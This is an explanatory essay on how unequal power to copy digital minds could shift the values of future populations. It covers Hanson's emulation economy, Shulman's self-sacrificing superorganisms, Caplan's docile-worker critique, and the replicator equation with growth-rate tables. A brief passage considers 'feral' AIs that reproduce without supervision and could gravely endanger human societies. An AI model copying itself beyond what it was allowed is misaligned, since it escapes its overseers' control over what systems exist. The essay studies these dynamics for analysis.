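# How unequal power to create digital minds could change the values of future populations

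## The argument and what each step assumes

Digital minds are minds that run on computer hardware. They include AI systems and emulations, which are working models of particular human brains, and the term leaves open whether any of them are conscious. Several writers have argued that the values of a population with many digital minds could change even if no individual's values did. "Values" here means the preferences and moral convictions that guide what an agent does with its resources. New minds would cost money to create and run, and some people, firms and states could afford far more of them than others. The new minds would tend to want what their creators wanted, so the values of the biggest creators, or of the minds keenest to copy themselves, would become more common in the population. This change in how common different values are is called value drift. The reasoning is the same as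 in biology, with values in place of inherited traits.

The economist Robin Hanson worked out an early version of the argument about emulations, which he called uploads, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Carl Shulman and Bostrom later gave a compact account of why digital populations could grow so fast in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). That paper is mostly moral philosophy and asks how humans could live alongside "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. It lists nine routes by which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries. The first, reproductive capacity, matters most for the selection argument.

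### What a copy costs

A digital mind is software, so anyone can copy it exactly in moments, and the copy does whatever the original does. A human takes nine months to be born and years to grow up, whereas a copied mind has the original's skills and convictions and, as Hanson noted, can start work at once. Shulman and Bostrom argue that as long as new hardware earns enough to cover its manufacturing cost, the number of minds could grow exponentially or faster until some other limit stops it. Population changes that would take humans several centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime.

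Copying the file is cheap, but each copy does nothing until someone pays for the processors, memory and electricity (compute, for short) to run it. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, puts the price of an AI chip in the tens of thousands of dollars, with demand still ahead of supply. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the machines of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That figure overstates the cost of running existing models because it includes spending on research and on training new ones.

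The supply of hardware is growing quickly. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. A given amount of hardware can also run more AI agents (models that work through tasks on their own) than before. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while raw compute grew only 2.6 times, so each unit of compute could run nearly twice as many agents by the end of the year.

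The makeup of a digital population could change even if the hardware did not grow. An operator can delete a mind and immediately run the newest version in its place, and Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make this very frequent.

All these figures come from AI systems, because nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Scientists can map every connection in a roundworm with 302 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a full map at that scale as far beyond present technical and economic means. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts emulation a few decades off. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), identifies a shortage of good experimental data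 as a bigger obstacle than hardware or algorithms. It also shows the cost of mapping falling from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 towards about $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping one human brain would still cost about $86 billion. Each copy after that would cost only its hardware, and this difference in cost would strongly favor the first few people scanned.

### Five premises

Here, the creator of a new mind is whoever pays for it to exist, which could be a person, a firm, a state or another digital mind. A lineage is a creator and the minds descended from it, by copying or by design. The argument needs five premises.

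1. Creating minds takes capital. The chip prices above bear this out for now, though the cost is dropping fast: Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that a given level of AI performance has become about 13 times cheaper each year since 2023. Cheapness alone does not remove the advantage of the rich, who can buy more minds at any price above zero. If minds cost nothing at all, wealth would have no effect on numbers and only the wish to create would count.

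2. Creators differ in capital and in willingness to create. The two differences need not go together, since a rich owner may want no new minds, and a poor emulation that wants copies may be able to borrow against the copies' future wages. The differences also have to line up with values. If rich and poor creators held the same mix of convictions, the growth of the rich lineages would leave the mix as it was. And if capital and willingness were equal everywhere, all lineages would grow at the same pace and no share would move.

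3. New minds tend to share their creators' values. How reliably a new mind has the values its creator wanted is its fidelity. Hanson expected copying to transmit values far more reliably than human parents do. There is a catch, which Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, handle with a qualification: copying gives a population of identically motivated agents when the goals are non-indexical, meaning that they make no reference to the agent who holds them. A mind that wants a forest preserved makes a copy that wants the same forest preserved. A mind that wants to be rich itself makes a rival. Firms complicate things further, because a firm that builds workers may want them to be obedient, or to suit its customers, and have no interest in handing down convictions of its own. If fidelity is low, one lineage can swamp the others in number while the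 population's values stay as mixed as before.

4. Lineages earn returns that pay for further minds. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, report that the leading developers' revenues have recently grown about fivefold a year, which would bring them to roughly $1 trillion annually by the end of 2027. The hardware coming out of factories presupposes even more. With just a fifth of it earning money at current prices, Li and Bye calculate annual revenues of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion, and they warn that demand may not keep up. The revenue also belongs to the companies, so at present it is the companies that decide what to reinvest. Without reinvestment, a rich creator gets one large batch of minds and its share then stops rising.

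5. Nothing later resets the shares. War, revolution, confiscation or new law could all do so. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if upheavals kept their historical frequency but ran on digital timescales, a normal human lifespan would contain an implausibly large number of them. Digital populations are also open to a kind of conquest that human ones are not. An attacker who massacres people destroys the production he wanted, while one who hacks a data center can replace the minds and keep the machines. On the other side, the same authors think that AI systems built to enforce treaties and constitutions could make institutions extremely stable. If resets turn out to be common, the argument describes a tendency in the intervals between them and predicts no final state.

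The premise about capital is the most likely of the five to hold, at least at today's prices. The premises about fidelity and resets look the least certain, since each depends on technology and institutions that do not yet exist. But none of the five has to hold perfectly. Moderate fidelity or an occasional confiscation would slow the drift in values, and whether it would slow it enough to matter depends on the rates involved.

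### Whose values spread

The premises can support two different conclusions, which writers often conflate. In what may be called the owner version, the values that spread are those of whoever starts with the most compute, because they can pay for the most minds. In the replicator version, the values that spread are those of minds disposed to make more of themselves, regardless of who was rich at the start. Shulman and Bostrom include both when they worry about elections that depend on who is "willing and able to afford" the most copies of themselves as voters, with "able" corresponding to the owner version and "willing" to the replicator version.

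The difference between the owner and replicator versions is clearest when they imply different outcomes. Suppose one owner holds nine tenths of all compute and spends the income on telescopes, while another holds a tenth and spends all its spare income on copies of itself. The first owner's values should keep their majority under the owner version but eventually lose it under the replicator version.

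The two versions also have different implications for which values will spread. Rich owners might be devout, philanthropic or hedonistic, and the owner version would spread any of these values equally well, so one would forecast a later population's values from the present distribution of wealth. In the replicator version, only values that lead to growth spread. Bostrom and Shulman say that if nobody regulates the process, whatever is most reproductively fit in the very short run will override the values of existing governments and electorates. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the extreme case of "locust-like" value systems, which care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. But which values are fittest depends on the period considered. Hanson thought that minds which copied themselves wildly, just because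 they liked having copies, would gain numbers at first and later lose out to lineages that invested more patiently.

The two versions also differ in who does the selecting. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, contrasts domestication, in which humans plan which systems to keep, with AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without supervision. It argues that under domestication even a ruthless market may not favor selfish traits, but accepts that feral AIs competing in a truly Darwinian way could gravely endanger human societies. This contrast roughly matches the two versions, since an owner who decides which minds exist can decline to run those bent on copying themselves. But however tame the minds are, selection can still act among their owners, because those who reinvest most in new minds will tend to outgrow those who spend their income on other things. The replicator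 version can therefore come true even if no AI ever copies itself without permission.

### Three senses of "dominate"

A set of values could dominate by headcount if most minds hold it, by resources if its holders have most of the wealth or compute, or by votes if its holders can win elections. A lineage can be far ahead on one measure and far behind on another.

Take a world with 100 units of compute. One group owns 10 units, and its minds need a hundredth of a unit each, so it can run 1,000 of them. Everybody else together owns 90 units and runs minds that need a whole unit each, which makes 90 minds. The group now has 1,000 of the 1,090 minds, a headcount share of about 92%, and its resource share is still 10%. More generally, if a group has a share *r* of the compute and its minds cost 1/*k* as much to run as other minds, its headcount share is

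*kr* / (*kr* + 1 − *r*).

If a group has a fraction *r* of the compute and can run *k* times as many minds per unit of compute as everyone else, its minds are in the majority when *k* exceeds (1 − *r*)/*r*. A group with a tenth of the compute would need to run just over nine times as many minds per unit.

Gaps of this size in the resources needed to run a mind are plausible. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. Today's AI systems already differ widely in how much hardware they need. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running the most capable models. Li and Bye estimate that the same chips could support about 1.9 billion agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, which is roughly 11 to 58 times as many. An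 owner with a tenth of that hardware who ran only DeepSeek V4 Pro, while everyone else ran the most capable models, would have between 55% and 86% of all agents.

However, digital minds are hard to count. An agent in those estimates is one continuously running session, and it is far from clear that a session is a mind. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated about 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million, by comparing the text that OpenAI's models process with the amount a person processes in a day. Dividing the same compute by the estimated processing power of a human brain gave only about 100,000. Speed also makes the count ambiguous, since an owner can use the same hardware to run many slow minds or a few fast ones. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one.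 Resource share avoids most of these problems and is a better guide to who can build the next generation of minds.

People with a small share of resources could still be very rich. Shulman and Bostrom consider a division in which humans get 0.01% of resources and super-beneficiaries get the rest. They suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, this could be at least 90% as desirable as humans getting everything, because the total would be so large. Hanson likewise told people who did not want to be copied much to expect their descendants to be rich, but to make up a declining share of the population and hold a declining share of total wealth.

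A group with more minds can use its votes to gain more resources. If every mind had one vote, the group in the example would win every election with only a tenth of the compute, and it could then rewrite the rules on taxes and property. A welfare system could have a similar effect without an election. Shulman and Bostrom note that if digital minds multiplied fast enough, an equal basic income for every mind would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. Both results depend on the law. If a creator had to share a single vote with all its copies, making a thousand copies would not increase its voting power.

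## How cheap copying could select values in an emulation economy

Hanson's 1994 paper works out the replicator version one decision at a time, starting with a worker deciding whether to let someone copy her. He assumes that emulations arrive before anyone can write software as capable as a human mind. Human skill is therefore still scarce, most people still work for a living, and an emulation of a skilled person can earn a living too. He also assumes that engineers can reproduce a brain piece by piece without understanding how the whole brain thinks, so they can do little to redesign it. An employer who wants a different sort of worker has to copy a different person, which is why the choice of whom to copy matters so much in his account.

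### The contract lawyer's decision

Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who is already an emulation and does not care whether there are more minds like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start without them. Hanson supposes that she might agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living. That depends partly on whether the copy's wages, plus the interest on any endowment (wealth that a new mind receives at its creation), would cover some minimum standard of living.

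The need for an endowment would seem to restrict copying to people with money to give away. But if lawyers earn well above her minimum, the copy can manage without one, and can even start life in debt. It borrows the price of its own hardware and repays the lender out of its earnings. Suppose the hardware costs *D*, the yearly interest rate is *i*, and the lawyer wants the copy to have at least *m* a year after paying interest. She will accept a copy whenever the yearly wage *w* satisfies

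*w* ≥ *m* + *iD*.

If hardware costs $100,000, interest is 10%, and electricity, upkeep and everything else cost at least $20,000 a year, the lawyer accepts copies at any wage above $30,000. She or an outsider could lend the money, and Hanson notes that the deal might look more like a joint investment than a simple loan.

Hanson then drops the assumption that she is neutral. She may enjoy the company of copies and dislike competing with them for work. After weighing both, she is still willing to make copies at some expected income, and unless someone stops her, she will keep making them until the wage falls to that level.

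The other lawyers cannot prevent this by refusing to copy themselves. Suppose lawyers earn $150,000 at first and most would never make a copy that earned less than $100,000. As long as the wage is above $30,000, the willing lawyer and her lender can gain from one more copy, and her copies can fill any number of vacancies. Hanson concludes that the wage will drop to near the lowest that any one such lawyer accepts. His argument requires only a few willing people, enough that they cannot conspire to keep wages high. Many of the original lawyers lose their work even though the number of lawyers has risen, and copies of one person now make up a large fraction of the profession. The usual attitude in the profession about what pay is acceptable has changed completely without anyone changing her mind.

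Hanson lists several things that would slow this down. Early emulations lack ordinary bodies, so he expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. A large family of identical minds may be short of new ideas, which would hurt it in creative trades, though standardized workers may find it easier to build a reputation in a trade like contract law. Jobs also take time to learn, and if no emulation has trained for a profession, someone has to pay for the training as well as the hardware. To recover its training costs, a family might decide centrally how many copies to make and sell its labor well above cost, as software companies do. This could keep wages high for a long time, but only where no other family has similar skills.

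### What the lenders select

Hanson describes two points at which wages could stop falling. They could stop when almost no capable emulation thinks copies are worth making at that pay. Or they could fall to the subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of running a mind. Cutting workers' standard of living any further would then reduce their productivity so much that they could not afford even the lower standard.

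Hanson thinks that if people's values stayed as they are, wages would stop falling early, because few people who would make productive emulations are willing to work for subsistence. But emulations willing to work for less would make more copies of themselves, so he expects the dominant values to become those of the few initial emulations willing to work for the lowest wages, and quite soon. Wages here are measured per unit of output, so an emulation can also undercut others by working faster. After this initial selection, values would change further only as individuals aged or adapted to extreme circumstances.

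Investors could speed up this selection beyond the pace of blind evolution. A capable borrower who needs little and adapts to anything is the most likely to repay a loan, so Hanson expects lenders to look for the few capable people with the most "extreme and pliable values". Someone might go further and alter minds with the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, restarting each trial from the same saved state until something worked. Hanson does not advocate this, and he suspects it would be unnecessary because ordinary human values are varied and flexible enough.

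Loans also allow a group of copies to become numerous without becoming wealthy. When the wage reaches $30,000, each copy in the example pays $10,000 in interest and lives on the rest. The lawyer's attitudes have spread through the profession, but the return on the hardware goes to the people who financed it. Hanson therefore thinks ordinary humans could get richer while their own wages collapsed, if they owned shares in the firms that lent to emulations. Most minds could then hold the values of a few willing copiers, while most wealth belonged to people who had never copied themselves. In that case, the replicator version from the previous section would be true of the population, and the owner version would be true of resources.

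### Why copying for its own sake loses

Hanson expects emulations that copy themselves without restraint to lose out in the end, because new copies cost money. Over many rounds of copying, selection should therefore favor lineages that earn the highest long-term return on everything they invest in, including copies, new skills and leisure.

A lineage that copies itself eagerly can be more numerous at first and still be overtaken. In an invented example, two lineages each start with 100 units of wealth, and a copy costs one unit. The eager lineage spends everything on copies, many of which find only marginal work, and its wealth grows by 2% a year. The careful lineage makes 60 copies, spends the other 40 units on training and equipment, and grows by 5% a year. If both keep to these proportions, the careful lineage is richer after one year and more numerous after 18. After 50 years it has about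 690 members and the eager one about 270.

The lawyer's lineage could lose in the same way if it kept adding copies that never repaid their hardware. So willingness to accept low pay, which succeeds in the first stage of Hanson's story, helps later only to the extent that it raises the lineage's return. Hanson expects emulations to give up "frills" that add nothing to long-term productivity but keep whatever rest and comfort paid for itself, so they would not become as poor as possible. He also expects them to lose interest in raising children, since an adult copy can start work at once, though he thinks this interest may be the hardest human value to change. How patient the winning lineages would be is a separate question that depends on how they trade present consumption against growth.

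This conclusion is less secure than the one about wages. Wages can fall as soon as lenders, factories and a few willing people exist, but selection for long-term return needs many rounds of copying under stable property rights. It also requires wealth to stay within lineages, because prudent management couldn't build up a family fortune if each copy lived on its wage and died in debt.

### Risk and the ending of a copy

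Hanson expects attitudes to death to change as well. Suppose that a copy costs one unit to make and has a 90% chance of running out of money, after which the owner of the hardware evicts it and it stops running. The other 10% of the time it returns 15 units, so the average return is 1.5 units. A lineage that makes a thousand such copies for unrelated ventures will almost certainly profit, though about 900 of them will be evicted. A mind that sees each eviction as a death will probably refuse to make the copies. Another might compare eviction to being too drunk at a party to remember it afterwards, because only the experience since the last copy is lost. Hanson expects selection to favor minds that take the second view.

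Losses on a thousand separate ventures average out, but a lineage that repeatedly stakes everything on one venture will eventually lose everything and have nothing left to copy with. In a footnote, Hanson suggests that evolution would favor values roughly logarithmic in the returns to short, independent periods. On a logarithmic scale, halving the lineage's wealth is as bad as doubling it is good. A lineage with these values would take large risks with single copies but be careful with its total wealth.

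### A thousand clans

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expanded the paper into a book-length forecast. He calls emulations "ems", and all the copies of one original human a "clan". He assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and minds that engineers can adjust in small ways but cannot usefully reorganize. He expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities once about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments.

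Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans. On *The Jim Rutt Show*, a podcast, Robin Hanson estimated that most ems would be copies of a few hundred originals, even with ten billion humans available to scan. The concentration would slowly increase. The abstract of *Variations*, a chapter in his book *The Age of Em*, attributes this to further adjustments, growing knowledge of which clans suit which jobs, and random drift in how much capital each clan has. Through that drift, a clan's values could also spread by luck.

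Drawing emulations from only a few hundred or a thousand originals, out of billions of people, would change the mix of values before any copying race began. Hanson compares these originals to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medalists. He expects them to be smart, gritty, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and calm, and also married, religious and early to rise. They would be workaholics who perhaps work 12 hours of each subjective day. Hanson lists these traits because he thinks they go with productivity. A religious population would result even if no employer cared about religion, as long as the best workers were religious more often than other people. A conviction unrelated to work could also become common because several of the originals happened to hold it.

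The book discusses ability far more than willingness to accept low pay, which was the main point of the lawyer's example. Copying makes the ablest workers as plentiful as any others, so employers no longer have to pay extra for talent. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on the website Econlib, Hanson predicts that ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than people do today, because lawyers would no longer cost more. In the same passage, he says the forecast of low wages assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves into new jobs and that ems don't organize to avoid competing with each other.

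The book also describes how the change in attitudes to ending would show in daily life. An em starts the working day by making a "spur", a copy that does one task, often an hour long, and then ends or retires. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, although whatever they learn is lost. He expects them to do most of the work. The em who makes a spur thinks of its ending as choosing not to remember a part of herself.

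### Copies that sacrifice themselves for the group

If ems accept being ended for the sake of an hour's work, they might also accept it for the sake of a larger group. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favor "superorganisms," groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

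The advantage comes from being able to delete copies that do not object. Human output varies a lot with tiredness, distraction and boredom. A superorganism could save an emulation at its freshest and most alert, run a copy of that state for each short task, delete it, and give the hardware to another fresh copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The superorganism could also try different kinds of teaching on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best pupil as the template for the next generation and delete the others. It could staff whole organizations with workers whose loyalties it knew, because it could test copies thoroughly and delete them before their values diverged.

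Near the subsistence wage, even a much smaller advantage would let superorganisms displace self-concerned emulations. Suppose self-concerned emulations produce $100 a day on one unit of hardware, and competition has pushed the daily rent to $100. A superorganism that produces $110 on the same unit can offer $105 and still profit, but the self-concerned emulations can't afford that rent. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily become most of the emulation population in an unregulated market. They could also earn more from their inventions. If a newly improved emulation copied itself without limit, competition among the copies would soon eliminate its high wage, but an emulation whose copies shared stable values could limit copying and keep the profit without patent law.

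Shulman thinks people with suitable attitudes already exist. Some agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity matters and personal identity does not. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Other people hold a narrower view of survival but would give their lives for a cause. An emulation that cared only about its own descendants would also have a reason to make them loyal to each other. If it cared equally about two descendants, B and C, it would do best if B and C cared equally about each other too.

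Countries that banned such groups might fall behind those that allowed them. Shulman imagines a war in which one side strikes first and loses 90% of its people in the retaliation. This would be a catastrophe for a nation of self-concerned individuals, but a superorganism could rebuild its numbers on captured hardware and regard the losses as ordinary deletions. He allows an exception for a global government able to control the competition, which superorganisms might help set up.

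In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that coordination can be very valuable but doubts that shared values are an easy way to get it. Organisms and firms achieve a good deal of loyalty on a small scale, while species and nations achieve much less, which suggests that values get harder to keep aligned as groups grow. Always returning to one saved template also has a drawback. Copies that work at different tasks adapt to them in different ways, and there may be no way to merge everything they learn into one mind, so the template that is best on average may be worse at each task than a specialist. Human minds have also evolved over a long time to work in loyal teams, so pushing them further in that direction might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

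Hanson argues that most of the gains are available through property, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an em can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. Such agreements would select somewhat for minds that accept these terms peacefully, but much less strongly than a superorganism's demand for total devotion would. He concedes that when many workers are copies of one intensely trained em, they will agree on values more easily and so coordinate a bit better.

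Hanson's point about lost learning is strong for work that takes months but weak for work that takes an hour, where his own spurs are already close to what Shulman describes. Even if the gain from shared values is small, Shulman's bidding argument requires only a small net gain. Hanson would need to show that the costs cancel the gain entirely, which they might for very large groups. Both kinds of competition therefore seem likely to favor minds untroubled by the ending of a copy, but it is much more speculative that they would favor devotion to a group of billions.

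### Would the winners be docile?

Hanson usually predicts what ems would do from what humans do in similar situations. His colleague Caplan criticized this method in a review on Econlib, asking why copies of a tiny, hand-picked sample of people would resemble ordinary people. He argued that employers would choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint.

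Caplan (2016) later set out the argument in five steps. Most people would not regard ems as human, and the law would reflect that view. Humans would at first control which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, so self-interested creators could choose slavery. The only selfish reason to treat workers better, he says, is that an employer does not know how much each can do. Copying removes this uncertainty, because an employer can give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve and demand the same from all the others. Finally, he sees little reason for human control to lapse. Kinder treatment would become more expensive as the em economy grew, and workers bred for docility, like farm animals, would be unlikely to rebel. Caplan does not believe that ems would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome for humans.

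The dispute affects whose values would spread. Hanson's lawyer decides for herself whether to be copied, so her own attitudes spread. In Caplan's version, the owner decides, the workers' values amount to obedience, and the owners' values determine what all the work is for. Hanson expected the human share of income to fall slowly. Caplan replied, in a passage Hanson quotes in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, that humans would keep all the wealth because ems would own nothing.

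Hanson's first defense, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, was that human workers have already varied a good deal in how submissive and hard-working they are without becoming unrecognizable. Men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours of work a week between about 1820 and 1850. Workers in rich countries today accept more open ranking and dominance at work than most foragers or farmers would have. Ems, he argued, could go somewhat further in the same direction and still be similar enough to humans for useful comparison. He also argued that threats of pain help only with routine, physical labor, and that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, who don't work under threat of torture.

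Caplan replied, also on Econlib, that the research on motivation studies workers who are free to quit. As a counterexample, he cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and produced a bomb quickly. He granted that Soviet and Nazi slave labor was usually unproductive, but said this was because the camps were meant to crush enemies, not to maximize output. The example of the scientists supports his claim about fear better than his claim about docility, because they were an elite chosen for ability, and naturally docile workers would hardly need to be threatened.

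Caplan had said that at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong if employers copied robot-like people and enslaved them. Hanson then challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan lowered his estimate to 80% after doing so. Hanson counted 12 disagreements among 19 usable claims, or 63%, and half of the 12 came from the premise that ems would be robot-like. He added that both of them expect competition to favor the most productive combination of people, training and organization, and that he had found no research showing docile or terrorized workers to be the most productive in modern jobs. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called some statements in Hanson's account of the research on slavery simply wrong.

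Two practical points also count against Caplan. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson points out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would be either volunteers who expected decent treatment for their copies or people killed against their will. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey observed that ems might think so fast that an owner's daily check would come only once every three or four years of their own time. A company that relied on such infrequent supervision would probably lose to one that gave its managers more discretion. Hanson's further argument, that low wages leave little profit in owning slaves, is a weaker answer to Caplan, because an employer with nothing to gain from owning workers would still prefer docile ones if they produced more.

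A more extreme worry is that employers would drug and alter ems until they thought only about the task in front of them. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, whom Hanson quotes in *Alexander on Age of Em*, expected this. Hanson replied that breaks raise output, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and that love and sex help people form working relationships. He made this claim only for the early em era and offered no assurance about later eras, when minds with no aim but growth might be possible.

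Neither economist has evidence that fits the case well. Today's most productive people can quit, and no employer can copy them or rerun their working day. But Caplan cites one historical episode, while a large body of research points the other way, and the qualities that make people good at complex work (initiative, judgment, a willingness to disagree) are not obviously compatible with extreme submission. Some selection for accepting hard work and authority seems probable on either view. A population of human robots would emerge only if employers found that extreme submission barely reduced workers' ability.

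### How much selection the story needs

Employers might not have to search hard for unusual people, though Hanson and Caplan both write as though they would. In *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion in an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a commenter whom another participant addresses as Robin, apparently Hanson, calls it fanciful to imagine selecting people who would donate everything to an employer. The relevant question is whether someone would create copies knowing that they would earn low wages. If a large fraction of people would, employers could find willing workers with very little selection.

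Employers would give up little ability to get willing workers if willingness were fairly common, but a lot if it were very rare. As a rough illustration, suppose they choose the 1,000 most able willing people from a population of ten billion, where ability is normally distributed and unrelated to willingness. If everyone is willing, the least able person chosen is about 5.2 standard deviations above average. If one person in ten is willing, that falls to about 4.75. If only one in a million is willing, employers have just 10,000 people to choose from, and it falls to about 1.3.

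Willingness to be copied for low-paid work may be fairly common. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* suggested that egoists who do not identify with their copies would agree to be copied on almost any terms. A commenter called Robin pointed out that low pay is less frightening than it sounds, because poor emulations need not suffer hunger, cold or sickness and could live in surroundings that people today would find luxurious. In his 1994 paper, however, Hanson thought that few suitable people would work for subsistence and expected the most extreme values to win. If willingness is common, the first generation of copies could hold fairly ordinary views on most subjects.

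Even if the first emulated workers are fairly ordinary, later generations might not be. Someone in the same discussion objected that if comfortable surroundings distracted workers even slightly, those who cared nothing for comfort would displace the others. The reply was that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting, but the objection applies to any trait that affects output. Being able to find willing workers easily limits how strange the population is at the start, but it doesn't stop lineages from competing afterwards.

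### What carries over to designed AI

Hanson's scenario depends on emulations arriving before other human-level AI. In *The Age of Em*, he estimated that other forms of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. A reviewer on Bayesian Investor listed this long delay in other AI among the book's least certain assumptions, along with the idea that emulations would stay too opaque for anyone to redesign. The assumed delay now looks like a mistake, since companies already sell the work of AI agents and nobody has emulated a human brain.

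The fall in wages requires workers that factories can produce cheaply, and these could be designed AIs instead of emulations. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers this possibility for artificial general intelligence and contrasts it with most economists' view that automation creates at least as many opportunities as it destroys. However, emulations in Hanson's paper borrow in their own names, whereas AI companies keep what their systems earn. As long as AI systems own nothing themselves, selection for long-term return would therefore act on the companies and their investors.

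The lawyer's consent has no equivalent in a designed system. Her attitude to low pay spread because she already had it and could refuse to be copied. A developer can try to build a worker that makes no demands instead of searching a human population for one. A designer might also leave out the fear of ending, which humans have for evolutionary reasons. Hanson's forecast of religious, married early risers does not apply to designed systems, because it depends on which traits occur together in humans.

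Shulman's argument applies to designed AI better than Hanson's reply does. Copies of a designed system can start out with identical aims, and there may be no evolved balance between loyalty and mental agility for a designer to upset. It would still be hard to combine what different copies have learned. Caplan's argument is also stronger for designed AI, because nobody has to volunteer for a destructive scan, the owner chooses the system's character from the beginning, and data on productive humans are weak evidence about whether a docile machine can do complex work. Much of the selection therefore shifts from the minds themselves to the people who build and buy them, at least while developers can reliably give a system the values they intend.

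## How quickly a difference in growth rates changes the population

The speed of selection depends on how much faster some groups grow than others, whether it acts on copied minds or on the companies that own designed ones. Biologists and game theorists describe this relationship with a standard equation.

### From growth rates to shares

Suppose that each group in a population holds its own set of values. Let *x* be a group's share of the population, *g* its growth rate, and *ḡ* the average growth rate of the whole population, with each group counted in proportion to its share. The replicator equation is

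d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*g* − *ḡ*).

The left side is the speed at which the share changes. A group's share rises while the group grows faster than average and falls while it grows more slowly. Faster-growing groups make up more and more of the population, which raises the average, so a group that is ahead of the average today can fall behind it later without slowing down.

The equation works for both headcount shares and resource shares, as long as the growth rates measure the same quantity as the shares. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) count each fixed quantity of compute as one individual, so a large model counts as several individuals and the paper's shares are resource shares.

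With only two groups, there is a simpler form. A group that starts with *N*₁ members and grows at a steady rate *g*₁ has *N*₁e^(*g*₁*t*) members after *t* years, where e is about 2.718. The rest of the population starts with *N*₂ members, grows at *g*₂, and reaches *N*₂e^(*g*₂*t*). Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds of belonging to the group:

odds after *t* years = starting odds × e^((*g*₁ − *g*₂)*t*).

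A 1% share of the population is odds of 1 to 99, and a 50% share is even odds. The odds grow exponentially at a rate equal to the difference between the two growth rates, regardless of how high or low both rates are. Biologists use the same relationship to measure competition between cancer cell lines, as in *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy*, and between strains of bacteria living in insect cells, as in *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution*.

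These rates are continuous, so a population growing at 100% a year multiplies by e each year rather than doubling. If growth comes in yearly steps, the odds multiply each year by (1 + *g*₁)/(1 + *g*₂). The two versions give similar answers when the rates are small.

### From one percent to a majority

To grow from 1% to 50% of the population, a group must multiply its size relative to everyone else by 99. The number of years this takes is ln 99, or about 4.6, divided by the difference in annual growth rates. The table gives this time for several differences and starting shares.

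| Lead in growth rate | From 1% to 10% | From 1% to 50% | From one in a million to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points a year | 480 | 920 | 2,760 |
| 2 points | 120 | 230 | 690 |
| 10 points | 24 | 46 | 138 |
| 100 points | 2.4 | 4.6 | 14 |

Two human populations with slightly different birth rates could differ in growth rate by half a point. With that lead, a 1% minority would take about 900 years to become a majority. With a lead of a hundred points, it would take less than five years, but such a lead would be very hard to achieve. If everyone else grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's AI computing capacity does, a group would have to grow about ninefold a year to be a hundred points ahead.

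A group that starts out much rarer than another doesn't need proportionally longer to reach a majority. With the same growth advantage, a group that begins as one in a million takes only three times as long as one that begins at 1%, though it is ten thousand times rarer. A few unusual minds could therefore become a majority if they kept growing faster than the rest, which is why Hanson's argument about wages needed only a few willing lawyers.

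The share follows an S-shaped curve. With a ten-point lead in growth rate, a group at 1% of the population gains only about a tenth of a percentage point in a year, while a group at 50% gains two and a half. The yearly gains then shrink, and going from 50% to 99% takes another 46 years. An observer who looked only at the share might notice very little for the first two decades, although the odds would have been growing at the same rate throughout.

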